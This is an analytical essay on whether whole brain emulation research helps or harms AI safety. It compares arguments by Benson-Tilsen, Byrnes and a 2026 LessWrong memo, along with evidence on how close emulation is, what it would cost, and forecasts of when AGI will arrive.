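The report of a 2011 workshop estimated that humanity had roughly a 14% chance of a "win" if de novo AI, friendly or not, came first. Despite that low estimate, it argued against speeding up emulation technology in general. In an online discussion of the report, people at the Singularity Institute confirmed that the argument also applied to speeding up de novo AI, and agreed that it did not rule out speeding up particular parts of emulation research.

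Wei Dai, who took part in that discussion, saw three remaining options: pushing the parts of emulation research that help neuromorphic AI least, pushing friendly AI ahead of AI in general, or trying to make humans more intelligent. He thought the second was very hard. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. He guessed that emulation research might offer more safe topics, though he said he knew much less about it. A fair comparison has to count the risk that either emulation research or friendly AI research speeds up dangerous AI.

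It is hard to tell which research topics are safe. In May 2014 John Maxwell raised this question on the forum LessWrong about OpenWorm, a project to simulate *C. elegans* cell by cell. His post, *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, takes its name from the policy of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Hanson's advice to speed up the modelling of brain cells conflicts here with Bostrom's preference for funding scanning. Researchers can probably learn little about human intelligence from a worm with 302 neurons, but the methods for modelling its cells might also work for larger brains.

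80,000 Hours lists the objection in its profile of emulation, along with the simpler objection that an upload is itself a form of transformative AI, so research that brings uploads closer also brings a dangerous transition closer, even if nobody else uses the results.

### Why half an emulation could be worse than none

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made the fullest version of the objection in 2026, in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He thinks a true upload could raise her own intelligence and then find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone. But he also thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm, and that a project that makes real progress will most likely end up in that range.

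He defines a partial emulation broadly, as anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even if it can't speak or learn. An accurate long-term simulation of one neuron might qualify. He also includes the tools and knowledge that would let someone build one. He considers ordinary neuroscience fairly unlikely to produce partial emulations soon, but an emulation project can't reach its goal without them.

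The argument starts from the premise that researchers will learn to emulate some parts of the brain long before others, because some regions are easier to reach, some processes take milliseconds and others days, and biologists understand some kinds of cell much better than the rest. Benson-Tilsen considers the alternative, in which a project has no brain data for the first 95% of the work and then gets it all at once. That would leave no partial emulations to worry about, but he finds it very unlikely. Grace compares emulation to a lock that suddenly opens. Such a sudden arrival would be bad for a society that needs time to prepare, but it would considerably weaken the spillover objection.

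The next step in the argument is that AI developers could use parts of an emulation. One reader of the essay proposed starting with fruit flies and mice, arguing that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen replied that someone else could take the mouse's cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its learning, make it many times larger and train it as AI developers train their own systems. Even a very careful emulation team could therefore supply the main component of a dangerous AI.

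The same reader pointed out that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without any help from brain research. Benson-Tilsen's answer, the best part of his case, is that the plan to save the world with an upload assumes the upload could do something decisive that the companies' AI can't. If so, the project will have put that ability into a computer, probably before it could reproduce a complete human character.

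Supporters of uploads could reply that they want an upload for her values, not for any special ability. If she were about as capable as the AI of the day but much easier to trust, she could be useful even though her brain contained nothing that AI developers lacked. But she would then be no more capable than the AI she was supposed to control.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Engineers will not be able to measure everything in a human brain, so they will have to infer some of it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Benson-Tilsen quotes at length, expects that recording individual cells across a human brain will never be possible. The report proposes learning from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying the rule to scans of larger brains. Its best example is a 2021 study of mouse cortex by Holler and colleagues, which found that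 the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

Benson-Tilsen answers that synaptic strength is only one of many things an emulation needs. Neurons also change shape and switch genes on and off over minutes, hours and days, and those changes are harder to infer from a scan. A team that can't model these changes could train a neural network to stand in for them and adjust it until the whole emulated brain seems to work.

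It is much easier to measure whether a mind works than whether it works as a person's would. Training will therefore tend to find a learning rule that works, but not necessarily the human one. Benson-Tilsen imagines an emulation that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually becomes less like one because it learns everything new in an inhuman way. Each gap that engineers fill through such training makes the emulation more capable but weakens the reason for trusting it. The engineers will also have shown AI developers how to turn a piece of a brain into a working AI.

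How bad this is depends on what the engineers train the network to do. Training it to match recordings from real neurons should keep it closer to a human than training it to do well at tasks. Benson-Tilsen expects even imitation to produce something that looks right but doesn't work the way a human does, and he cites language models as an example.

Some people hope to avoid the problem by leaving learning out. If fast electrical signals account for most of the brain's computation, a team could copy those and leave out the slower chemistry that might be most useful to AI developers. The resulting upload could not form new concepts or lasting memories. Benson-Tilsen guesses that an uploaded person who lasts a minute would be about as useful as a current language model. He allows that he could be wrong, and that such a copy might be both useful and fairly easy to make.

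### Secrecy and bans

Partial emulations would matter less if nobody outside the project could obtain them. Benson-Tilsen finds it implausible that a single well-funded laboratory could keep all its work secret until it was running an emulation of a person, because the research would take many years and a large staff. People change jobs and take what they know with them. Other laboratories can also learn that something is worth attempting just by hearing that it has worked.

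He also considers a project that copies a brain without trying to understand it. The project would scan the brain atom by atom, run the result, and disband without publishing if the simulation failed. The plan is coherent, but he doesn't think it would succeed, because most proposals for making emulation practical replace some of the copying with simplified models. A method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of one.

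A ban on AGI research would not clearly solve the problem either. The reader who wanted to start with mice thought emulation would be the safest thing to fund under such a ban. Benson-Tilsen replied that emulation research *is* AGI research and would keep producing the kind of discovery that a ban is meant to prevent. Without a ban, uploads may have little chance of arriving before AI, so an uploads-first plan may need a law that permits enough brain research to produce an upload but stops anyone from using the same results to build AI. Such a law is possible, but it would be much harder to write and enforce than a ban on training large models.

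### Why the value turns positive only at the end

Benson-Tilsen describes the value of emulation research as a curve with a knee. It goes down as partial emulations accumulate and rises above zero only when the project fully succeeds. Some invented numbers show what this means for a funder. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of producing a faithful upload, who would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points. It has a 60% chance of stalling after it has produced useful partial emulations, which would raise the risk by two points, and otherwise it achieves nothing. The expected benefit is one point and the expected harm is 1.2 points, so the world is slightly safer without the project. (This is generous to the project, because even a successful one could leak on the way.)

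Now suppose the project has gone ahead anyway, its partial emulations are already public, and its chance of success has risen to 20%. Most of the harm has already happened, and stopping would not undo it. Finishing is worth four points, minus any danger added by further discoveries. Someone could therefore oppose starting the project but support finishing it.

The size of the harm matters as much as the shape of the curve. If a stalled project raised the risk by half a point instead of two, the expected harm would be 0.3 points and the project would be worth funding from the start. Benson-Tilsen makes a good case that partial emulations will come first, but he has much less evidence about how much they would help AI developers.

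He says his verdict could change if developers find partial emulations much harder to exploit than he expects, or if somebody else has already worked out the brain's most dangerous algorithms but has not yet turned them into a powerful AI. In the second case, a project could race to add the missing information and produce an upload, since it would have little dangerous knowledge left to reveal. He also says that he is far from an expert in neuroscience, that most of his opinions on this are recent, and that he has not looked very hard for a plan that would survive his own criticism.

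### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

The exception Benson-Tilsen takes most seriously is connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defended it in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) and discussed it again in a long reply to the 2026 essay.

Byrnes divides the brain into the cortex and a "Steering Subsystem". The cortex runs what he takes to be one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and an AI developer who understood it might be able to build AGI. The Steering Subsystem contains the innate drives that make people want company or feel compassion. He compares this division to the one in AI research between building a system that pursues a goal and deciding what the goal should be. Developers can build AGI without solving the second problem, and most of them ignore it. Progress on it therefore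 does little to bring AGI closer, but could do a lot to make AGI safe.

Byrnes argues that a complete map would help much more with the drives than with the cortex. The cortex repeats similar circuits, and biologists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, along with a detailed dataset called MICrONS. A map is also a snapshot, so it can show what an animal has learned but not how it learns. The Steering Subsystem consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons that each do something different, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at this rate the work would take centuries. A map would help them decide which groups to study first, though it wouldn't show which one produces compassion.

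This is a more careful version of the search for safe topics that Wei Dai and Bostrom began, but it doesn't support building uploads. Byrnes wants the map so that people can design better motives for de novo AI, and he agrees with Benson-Tilsen that a project aimed at a true human upload would probably do harm. His *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) argues against the view, which he associates with Hanson among others, that engineers could copy a brain they do not understand. In his reply to Benson-Tilsen, he used the example of the 1972 video game Pong. The fastest computer available today could not simulate every transistor in the game's circuits at normal speed. A practical brain emulation would require someone to understand the brain's algorithm first, and by then that person could build AGI directly.

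Benson-Tilsen offers two objections to the connectomics plan. First, researchers have often claimed that their work would help safety a lot and AI only a little, and he thinks the results have been bad. Second, he compares the situation to a used-car lot, where there is probably a good car somewhere, but a buyer who can't tell which one it is should shop elsewhere. Byrnes thinks this is an overreaction. He says the risk of speeding up AI should count heavily against a project but not automatically rule it out, because almost any published work on alignment might speed up AI slightly. Byrnes seems right in principle, but his argument helps only funders who can judge the neuroscience.

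Benson-Tilsen suspects that research on drives is safe partly because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, and that it won't solve alignment for the same reason. He thinks that predicting what a very intelligent mind will end up doing requires knowing which of its values would survive its own reflection and self-modification. Byrnes answers that nobody solves this problem for the next generation of humans, who will also make decisions their parents can't foresee. Benson-Tilsen replies that the next generation will be human, so people already know roughly what it will value.

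Much of what remains between them is about time. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely to take over 20 years than under 20, and that treaties and social disapproval could delay it considerably. With numbers he calls possibly a caricature, he says he would not shorten a 30-year pause by two years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten. Byrnes gives somewhat less than even odds that AGI is more than 20 years away, and he doubts that anyone could suppress the basic research. If AGI will arrive whatever people do, it makes sense to accept a slightly earlier date for a better chance of being ready. (Byrnes doesn't expect even a bare-bones human connectome before about 2040, so his plan also needs AGI to hold off for a while.)

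### One day for $100 million

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo published on LessWrong in April 2026, is the only one of these works that tries to quantify how much emulation research would speed up AI. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research now would make AGI arrive about a day sooner.

The method multiplies the estimated fraction of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the estimated share of a year's relevant neuroscience that $100 million would buy. The second estimate assumes that the world spends between $1 billion and $2 billion a year on relevant neuroscience. The product is the acceleration as a fraction of a year.

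| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| How much sooner AGI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The answer doesn't depend on how far away AGI is. If AGI is twice as far off, neuroscience has twice as long to contribute, but $100 million is half as large a share of what the world will have spent on neuroscience by then.

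The first row matters most, and the evidence for it is historical. On a generous count, about 20% of the major ideas in deep learning owe something to neuroscience. The share is nearer 5% for the past 15 years and close to zero for the past five. Even the standard examples are doubtful. For instance, temporal-difference learning, a method for predicting future rewards, came from psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found a matching signal in the brain only years later.

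The memo also covers the possibility of a sudden breakthrough. If neuroscience had a 20% chance per decade of producing a discovery that brought AGI forward by five years, it would bring AGI forward by an average of one year per decade. This is the source of the 10% in the last column, which the memo describes as generous.

These figures are rough, and he notes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, including this one. Elsewhere the memo puts all basic neuroscience funding at about $0.5 billion a year. With that figure, $100 million would be a fifth of the total and the central estimate would rise to just over two days, which is far too small a change to affect the conclusion.

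The estimate is more sensitive to the assumption that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than an average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen claims that it helps far more, because emulation researchers have to get the brain's abilities working inside a computer. A one in 1,800 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years gives an expected acceleration of one day. If a particular project had a 1% chance of doing that, the expected acceleration would be 18 days. No one knows which of those chances is closer to the truth.

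### What the historical record can predict

Benson-Tilsen also has the impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but he says his argument doesn't depend on any having done so. He says neuroscience is hard and hasn't got very far, so AI researchers have had little to take from it. They could take a great deal from a project that came close to a true upload.

The record fits equally well with AI developers having nothing to learn from brains and with their having plenty to learn that nobody had yet managed to extract. More examples from the past would not settle which is true, because all of them come from a period when emulation was far away.

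The two estimates may also be compatible. Emulating a human would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, so $100 million is well under 1% of the price. Spent early, it would be unlikely to bring anyone near either a dangerous partial emulation or an upload. Most of the danger Benson-Tilsen describes would come from a programme large enough to have a real chance of success. The one-day estimate is therefore little reassurance for supporters of uploads first, because they need a programme of that size.

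Investment in neuroscience by AI companies could provide evidence on the disagreement sooner. The memo's author argues that if neuroscience were worth much more to AI than its small share of spending suggests, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not investing in it. Two days after he posted this, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Thomas Reardon, who led Meta's work on a wristband that reads nerve signals, was raising money for a company called Flourish. In June, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) put the reported total at $500 million.

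Flourish says it aims to build AI that uses far less energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, Reardon believes that AI uses thousands of times more, mainly because of how its models are structured and much less because of its hardware. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of the company's neuroscientists, who wants to collect brain data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". He adds that another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

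On this evidence, Flourish is trying to build neuromorphic AI and has no interest in copying any person's brain. Its existence shows that at least one well-funded company would use an emulation project's discoveries. It also weakens the memo's point about investment, but only slightly, because $500 million is less than 1% of the memo's estimate of annual world spending on AI research. Investors can also be wrong about whether AI developers still have anything to learn from brains.

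Flourish also makes it harder to estimate how much harm an emulation project could add. If the company is going to find the brain's algorithms anyway, a separate project might speed up the discovery very little. Benson-Tilsen replies that a second group can still add to the danger, especially a talented one attempting what others think impossible. If Flourish does produce an AI that learns as efficiently as a brain, the past 15 years will have been a poor guide to what neuroscience can do for AI. If it spends its money and finds nothing that AI developers want, the one-day estimate will look more accurate, although Benson-Tilsen could still argue that the company never got close enough to a working brain to find out.

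## 2023 to 2026: how near each technology is

The case for uploads first matters little in practice if AI is bound to arrive before them. In 2011 Salamon could treat the order as open because hardly anyone claimed to know when either technology would arrive. By 2023 many researchers expected AGI soon, and some of them thought work on emulation would have to speed up.

### A plan with a deadline

In May 2023, thirty researchers met near Oxford for two days to discuss whether whole brain emulation could be developed in time to reduce the danger from unaligned AI. Sandberg chaired the meeting with Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies. According to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), earlier discussions had mostly assumed that emulation was a long way off, while AGI might come early or late.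 As people came to expect AGI sooner, some began to wonder whether a concerted effort could produce human-like software minds soon enough to make a difference to AI safety.

The organisers thought this could work only if AGI was not extremely close, effort could speed up emulation a great deal, and the hurry did not create new risks or ethical problems. The first two conditions are in tension. The earlier AGI comes, the more reason there is to hurry, but the more a project has to speed up emulation to beat it. The third condition covers spillover, which the participants also worried about.

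Forecasts varied widely. Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher, had cut her expected time to dangerous AI from ten years to five. David Dalrymple presented a plan for uploading within ten years, in which AI would fill in whatever a scan of a dead brain left out. Robert McIntyre, of the company Nectome, thought it might be possible to upload a human within five years, after a scan of every synapse that would take a year and cost less than $100 million. That would be by 2028, but nobody has yet mapped more than a tiny piece of human brain in that much detail.

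The workshop ended with a vote on which projects to support. The three winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* evaluates each neuroscience approach to AI safety for both impact and feasibility. Both matter in judging emulation. If uploads would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points but had a 1% chance of arriving in time, working on them would lower expected risk by 0.2 points, the same as a method that lowers risk by one point and has a 20% chance of working. The paper describes detailed brain simulation as probably many years away and recommends copying selected features of human minds instead.

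### What researchers can record, map and model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of the technology since the 2008 roadmap. It estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. The work has three parts: recording neurons in living brains, mapping the wiring of dead ones, and building a model that fits both. The table gives roughly the best result for each part in four species.

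| | Neurons | Recording of single cells | Wiring map | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About half the neurons, for minutes | Complete, from about ten animals | 136 neurons and a body that crawls |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Top third of the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Nearly the whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | Up to a million neurons near the surface | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 52,000 detailed neurons in one patch of visual cortex |
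| Human | 86 billion | Tiny areas, in patients | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | All 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring |

The last column shows why the number of simulated neurons is a poor measure of progress. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes the human model, which a team at Fudan University ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real connections. The run showed that a computer can handle that many simple units, but the model was not a copy of anyone's mind.

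Recording is the hardest of the three parts to scale up. No one has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of the individual neurons in any animal. Researchers have come closest with the larval zebrafish, which has a transparent head and about 100,000 neurons. They can record roughly 80% of these neurons, but usually only about once a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second.

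The best method for recording neural activity in mice measures a million neurons twice a second, or two million measurements a second. Schons calculates that a full recording would need 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. He also estimates that recording has improved about a thousandfold in 40 years. At that pace, it would take about 50 more years to record a whole mouse brain and about 90 to record a human one. It may take longer, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can resolve individual cells only in the outer millimetre or so.

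Mapping a brain's wiring has no such limit, because a laboratory can slice a dead brain and take as long as it needs to image it. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues hope to infer the activity of large brains from their structure, using rules learned in small animals. Their whole plan depends on this inference, which no one has shown to work.

Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm C. elegans since 1986 and still cannot emulate the animal. One reason is that the worm wriggles so much that they lose track of its neurons under the microscope. Another is that its neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that drift to cells they are not wired to, which a wiring map leaves out. One team stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often took routes the map did not predict. Individual worms also differ more than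 biologists once thought, and as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections in one may be absent in another.

The best worm model, from 2024, has fewer than half of the animal's neurons. It can steer a simulated body towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its makers adjusted most of the connection strengths until the model's activity resembled that of real worms, rather than measuring them. This is a reasonable start, but many different settings can produce similar activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the model works as a worm does.

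### Brains that fire but do not learn

A model of firing predicts what a neuron will do next, given the signals reaching it now. A model of learning also has to predict how those signals will change the neuron and its connections, and so how it will respond later. These changes, called plasticity, can last less than a second or, as with the growth of new connections, for years.

A few minutes of recording is enough to study how neurons fire, but researchers have to follow the same neurons for days or longer to study learning. One project recorded a mouse's visual cortex for nearly 20 hours over six days. Another collected about 15 hours of recordings from flies in a week by filming a small number of neurons for 30 seconds every five minutes. Across all the species that Zanichelli and colleagues cover, recordings are at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life. Brain maps can't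 replace long recordings, because a laboratory has to kill an animal to map its brain and so can't map the same brain before and after it learns something.

Suppose a laboratory makes a perfect copy of a woman's brain at noon, except that the copy's connections stay fixed at their noon strengths. For a moment the two think alike, because much of what a brain does in a second or two depends on electrical activity already under way. Then someone tells them both that tomorrow's meeting has moved to Thursday. The woman's connections change slightly, and she remembers. The copy forgets the news once her attention moves on. From then on the two act on different information, and the difference between them grows. Real brains also seem to use very brief changes in their synapses to keep track of what has just happened, so a copy without even those would go wrong sooner.

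Nobody knows how long a human copy of this kind would stay accurate. One artificial network can predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds, but this is weak evidence about human copies because the network is limited mainly by a shortage of data. It was trained on recordings from only 284 worms, and its makers' results suggest that with about 8,400 it could predict roughly two minutes.

This gap especially damages the hope that uploaded researchers could spend thousands of subjective years on AI safety. A researcher who can't form memories can't follow a long argument, and notes won't help if she forgets the first page before she reaches the tenth. At the 2023 workshop, McIntyre suggested capturing the brain's changes with something like the networks behind language models, extended to take in an unlimited amount of past experience. This might let an upload remember what happens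 after uploading, but it would be the kind of machine-learned substitute that Benson-Tilsen distrusts.

A laboratory using a loose definition could also announce the first human brain emulation before it had built one that could form new memories. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, a minimal emulation needs nearly all of the neurons, an accurate wiring map, a variety of cell types, and at least simple model neurons that run on the timescale of real ones. This list omits learning, which Schons considers essential. Schons adds that no existing model has all the essential parts.

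### A fly with a body

So far, a complete map has helped most with the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 fly neurons and their 50 million connections. They took the number of connections between neurons from the map and used each neuron's predicted chemical signals to decide whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. The only number left to adjust was the strength of a single connection, which they assumed was the same everywhere. They set it so that strong stimulation of the fly's sugar sensors produced the right response in a neuron that extends the mouthparts.

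They then tested the model on other parts of the feeding system and on grooming. Its predictions matched 91% of 164 experimental results, which is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But its neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. It also leaves out learning and most of the slower chemical signals. Schons, who worked with Shiu on the 2025 report, says it is far from a complete virtual fly because it does not fly, sing or socialise.

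The model had no body, so the team judged its behaviour from the activity of its neurons. Other groups have built realistic fly bodies but simulated little of the brain. One of these bodies has 67 segments and can walk, fly and make sharp turns, controlled by an artificial network trained on recordings of real flies. A simulated fly can therefore look convincing even though no part of it copies a fly's neurons.

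Video of a brain model connected to a simulated body may not show how much the model controls. The model might control each movement in detail, or it might only send a start signal to software that already generates the walking movements. This is the main difficulty in judging demonstrations such as the one the company Eon Systems presented in March 2026. (Shiu holds equity in Eon, as the online summary of the 2025 report discloses.)

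A better test is to switch off a neuron in the model and see whether the simulated fly fails in the same way as a real fly without that neuron. Shiu and colleagues made such comparisons for feeding. The field still has no agreed standard for success, so Zanichelli and colleagues want it to adopt tests of behaviour and of responses to interference. Passing these tests would be an achievement, but it would tell us very little about human values, because flies don't have them.

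### What a human brain might cost

Schons first heard people seriously discuss emulation in 2023 and thought it absurd. That year, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that imaging a mouse brain's wiring would cost $200 million to $300 million. Software would trace the neurons through the images, and people would then correct its mistakes, which would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The project would take up to 17 years.

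He now thinks $100 million and five years might be enough. Laboratories can swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can show connections that once required electron microscopes. They can also label neurons with combinations of proteins that give each its own colour code. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, reduces the need for human correction by a factor of about 80. If that figure holds for a whole mouse brain, the $7 billion to $21 billion would fall to about $90 million to $260 million.

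A map is only part of an emulation. Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish would take $100 million and three to eight years. He estimates that, if that works, the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these numbers optimistic and gives them very wide error bars.

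| | Schons's estimate | If his error bars are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | About $1 billion, 2030s | About $10 billion, 2040s |
| Human | Tens of billions, late 2040s | Hundreds of billions, late 2060s to late 2090s |

Even the central estimate for a human assumes large savings no one has yet made. Schons calculates elsewhere in the essay that at today's equipment prices, the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he allows for the whole emulation. Prices have already fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals, but they would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human map to cost around $1 billion.

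His date also has some outside support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Sandberg and Bostrom put the chance of emulation by 2064 at about 50%. That date is later than his central estimate but well within his error bars. Computing power is unlikely to hold emulation up. Schons thinks about 20,000 graphics processors could run a very simple human-scale model today, although they would spend most of their time passing data to one another.

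AI could help, as it already has with tracing neurons. But Schons doubts that it will shorten the whole project dramatically, because much of the work is preparing and imaging tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done. An AI good enough to remove those delays might well be AGI, in which case AGI would have arrived before uploads.

Schons's dates are for a generic human brain, which may be the most important qualification for the uploads-first argument. Researchers will probably have to combine data from many people, so he expects that the first emulations won't preserve anyone's personality or memories. Such a mind would be more like Bradley and Saad's Emma than like a carefully chosen volunteer. Copying a specific person who is kind and sensible would take longer, and he gives no date for it.

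### Two forecasts of AGI

Whether any of this could happen before AGI depends on which AGI forecast one accepts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives medians of around the end of this decade for an automated coder, an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Such an AI would not necessarily be AGI, but it would help its owners build AGI sooner. Even if uploads arrived on Schons's optimistic date, they would come first only if AGI took more than 15 years to follow the automated coder. A long international pause might cause such a delay, but without one, AGI looks almost certain to come first.

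The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast was 2050, just after Schons's date for a human emulation. Together the two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

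The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the choice of forecast matters. It assumes that a human emulation is equally likely to arrive in 2048, 2068 or 2098, which roughly covers Schons's range. The first row represents the view of someone who is nearly sure that AGI will come soon, and the second roughly follows the institute's experts.

| View of AGI | AGI by 2048 | AGI by 2068 | AGI by 2098 | Chance that emulation comes first |
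|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | 95% | 98% | 99% | 3% |
| Slow | 38% | 58% | 79% | 42% |

The last column is the average chance that AGI has not yet arrived on each of the three dates, assuming that someone will certainly succeed in emulating a human brain. If the chance of success this century is only one half, the figures fall to about 1% and 21%. The second figure is still high enough to make it worth debating which technology should come first.

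The slow forecast may also make uploads seem more likely to arrive before dangerous AI than they are. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI could become very dangerous long before it met that standard, for instance if it were brilliant at programming and persuasion but mediocre at some other jobs. Uploads might then arrive in 2048, two years before AGI, and still be too late to prevent the harm they were meant to avert.

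Even if the long forecast is right, uploads may still not arrive on time. Schons's dates assume that someone pays for the work, but so far the field has a few hundred people and no programme of the size he describes. His forecast will get an early test, because his range for emulating a fly or a larval fish ends in about 2034. If nobody has done it by then, a human emulation in the 2040s will seem very unlikely.

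## 2026: a cost and benefit estimate for uploads that arrive after AGI

If AGI comes first, it might help people build uploads soon afterward. Salamon mentioned this possibility in 2011, and the LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is the most detailed attempt to work out whether such uploads would do any good. The memo accepts Schons's dates for emulation without AGI's help and expects AGI well before them, probably within five to ten years. It concludes that uploads would then come too late, cost too much and add too little safety to be worth much investment now. It considers only the period around the arrival of AGI and superintelligence, not later uses of uploads or whether they have moral status.

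### Why a superintelligence would still have to wait

In the 2026 estimate, the first human upload would come at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year after. A superintelligent AI could trace neurons through brain images almost for free and plan experiments far better than people can. It could do much less to speed up cell growth or the rate at which chemicals soak into tissue.

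| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons compute and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature |
| Test the whole method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Every failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Technicians have to prepare and image the tissue |

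Each step depends largely on the one before. Their times add up to between seven and 20 months, so finishing in six would require some steps to overlap.

For the first step, a laboratory would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it, wait, then preserve it and look at what had changed. Each measurement destroys the neuron and costs $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed, because nobody has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron. Simulating the molecules inside a synapse could replace many of these experiments, but each simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million even if programmers adapted the software to run on graphics processors, which they haven't done. With current methods, it would cost 10 to 100 times more. AI could lower the cost by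 finding better algorithms, though researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

The main difficulty with the scan is its scale. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and imaging it in a year would take roughly 16,000 fast microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers. A three-month scan would take four times as many of both. Manufacturers now make a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year. The chemistry would take several weeks however much equipment the laboratory had. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that failed to record an important molecule could not scan the brain again. The author therefore expects tests on mice first, and perhaps on monkeys.

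He admits he hasn't tried very hard to imagine what a superintelligence might invent instead. He doubts there is a shortcut because a scanner has to extract petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of information about one particular person from features about 15 nanometres across. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but at present speeds imaging a human brain would take millions of years. This is a good reason not to count on a shortcut, but it doesn't rule one out. Later uploads should be quicker than the first, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules their neurons follow.

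The author says that the memo's ideas are his and that he edited the main text extensively. Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed estimates and some mistakes. One appendix gives 6.5 hours as the time needed to image a cubic millimetre of tissue, while the main text gives the same time for a thousandth of that volume. The same appendix says that a one-millimetre block swells 16-fold to a width of 16 centimetres. The correct width is 1.6 centimetres, so the laboratory would have to handle a thousand times less gel. Neither mistake changes the timetable, because the estimate of 16,000 microscopes uses the correct imaging speed, but they suggest that the other appendix figures need checking. In a comment on LessWrong, Seth Herd agreed that emulation was a bad investment but didn't test the numbers. He mostly advised the author to explain how he had used AI, and remarked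 that almost nobody was reading the memo.

### $40,000 an hour

The author estimates that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. His central figure is 20,000, which at $2 per chip per hour would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

The upload needs most of its chips for their memory. A brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and a program that updated every one of them 10,000 times a second would need 400,000 to a million chips. But neurons in the cortex typically fire only one to five times a second, so the program can leave a synapse alone until a signal arrives and then calculate in one step how it has changed since the last one. This reduces the computation by a factor of perhaps 10 to 50, but the computer still has to store the state of every synapse. That takes about 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the upload needs about 44,000 chips.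 The central figure of 20,000 chips assumes that engineers can also delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tried in a realistic brain model. Without that assumption, the cost is about $80,000 an hour.

The upload's speed is limited because the simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. With 20,000 chips, the calculations for the neurons take about 11 microseconds per step. Even if signals passed between the chips instantly, the upload could run only about nine times faster than a person. Allowing time for communication, the author puts the practical limit at about five times human speed. Adding chips would shorten the calculations, but at 100 times human speed each step would have to finish in one microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to make a round trip across the network.

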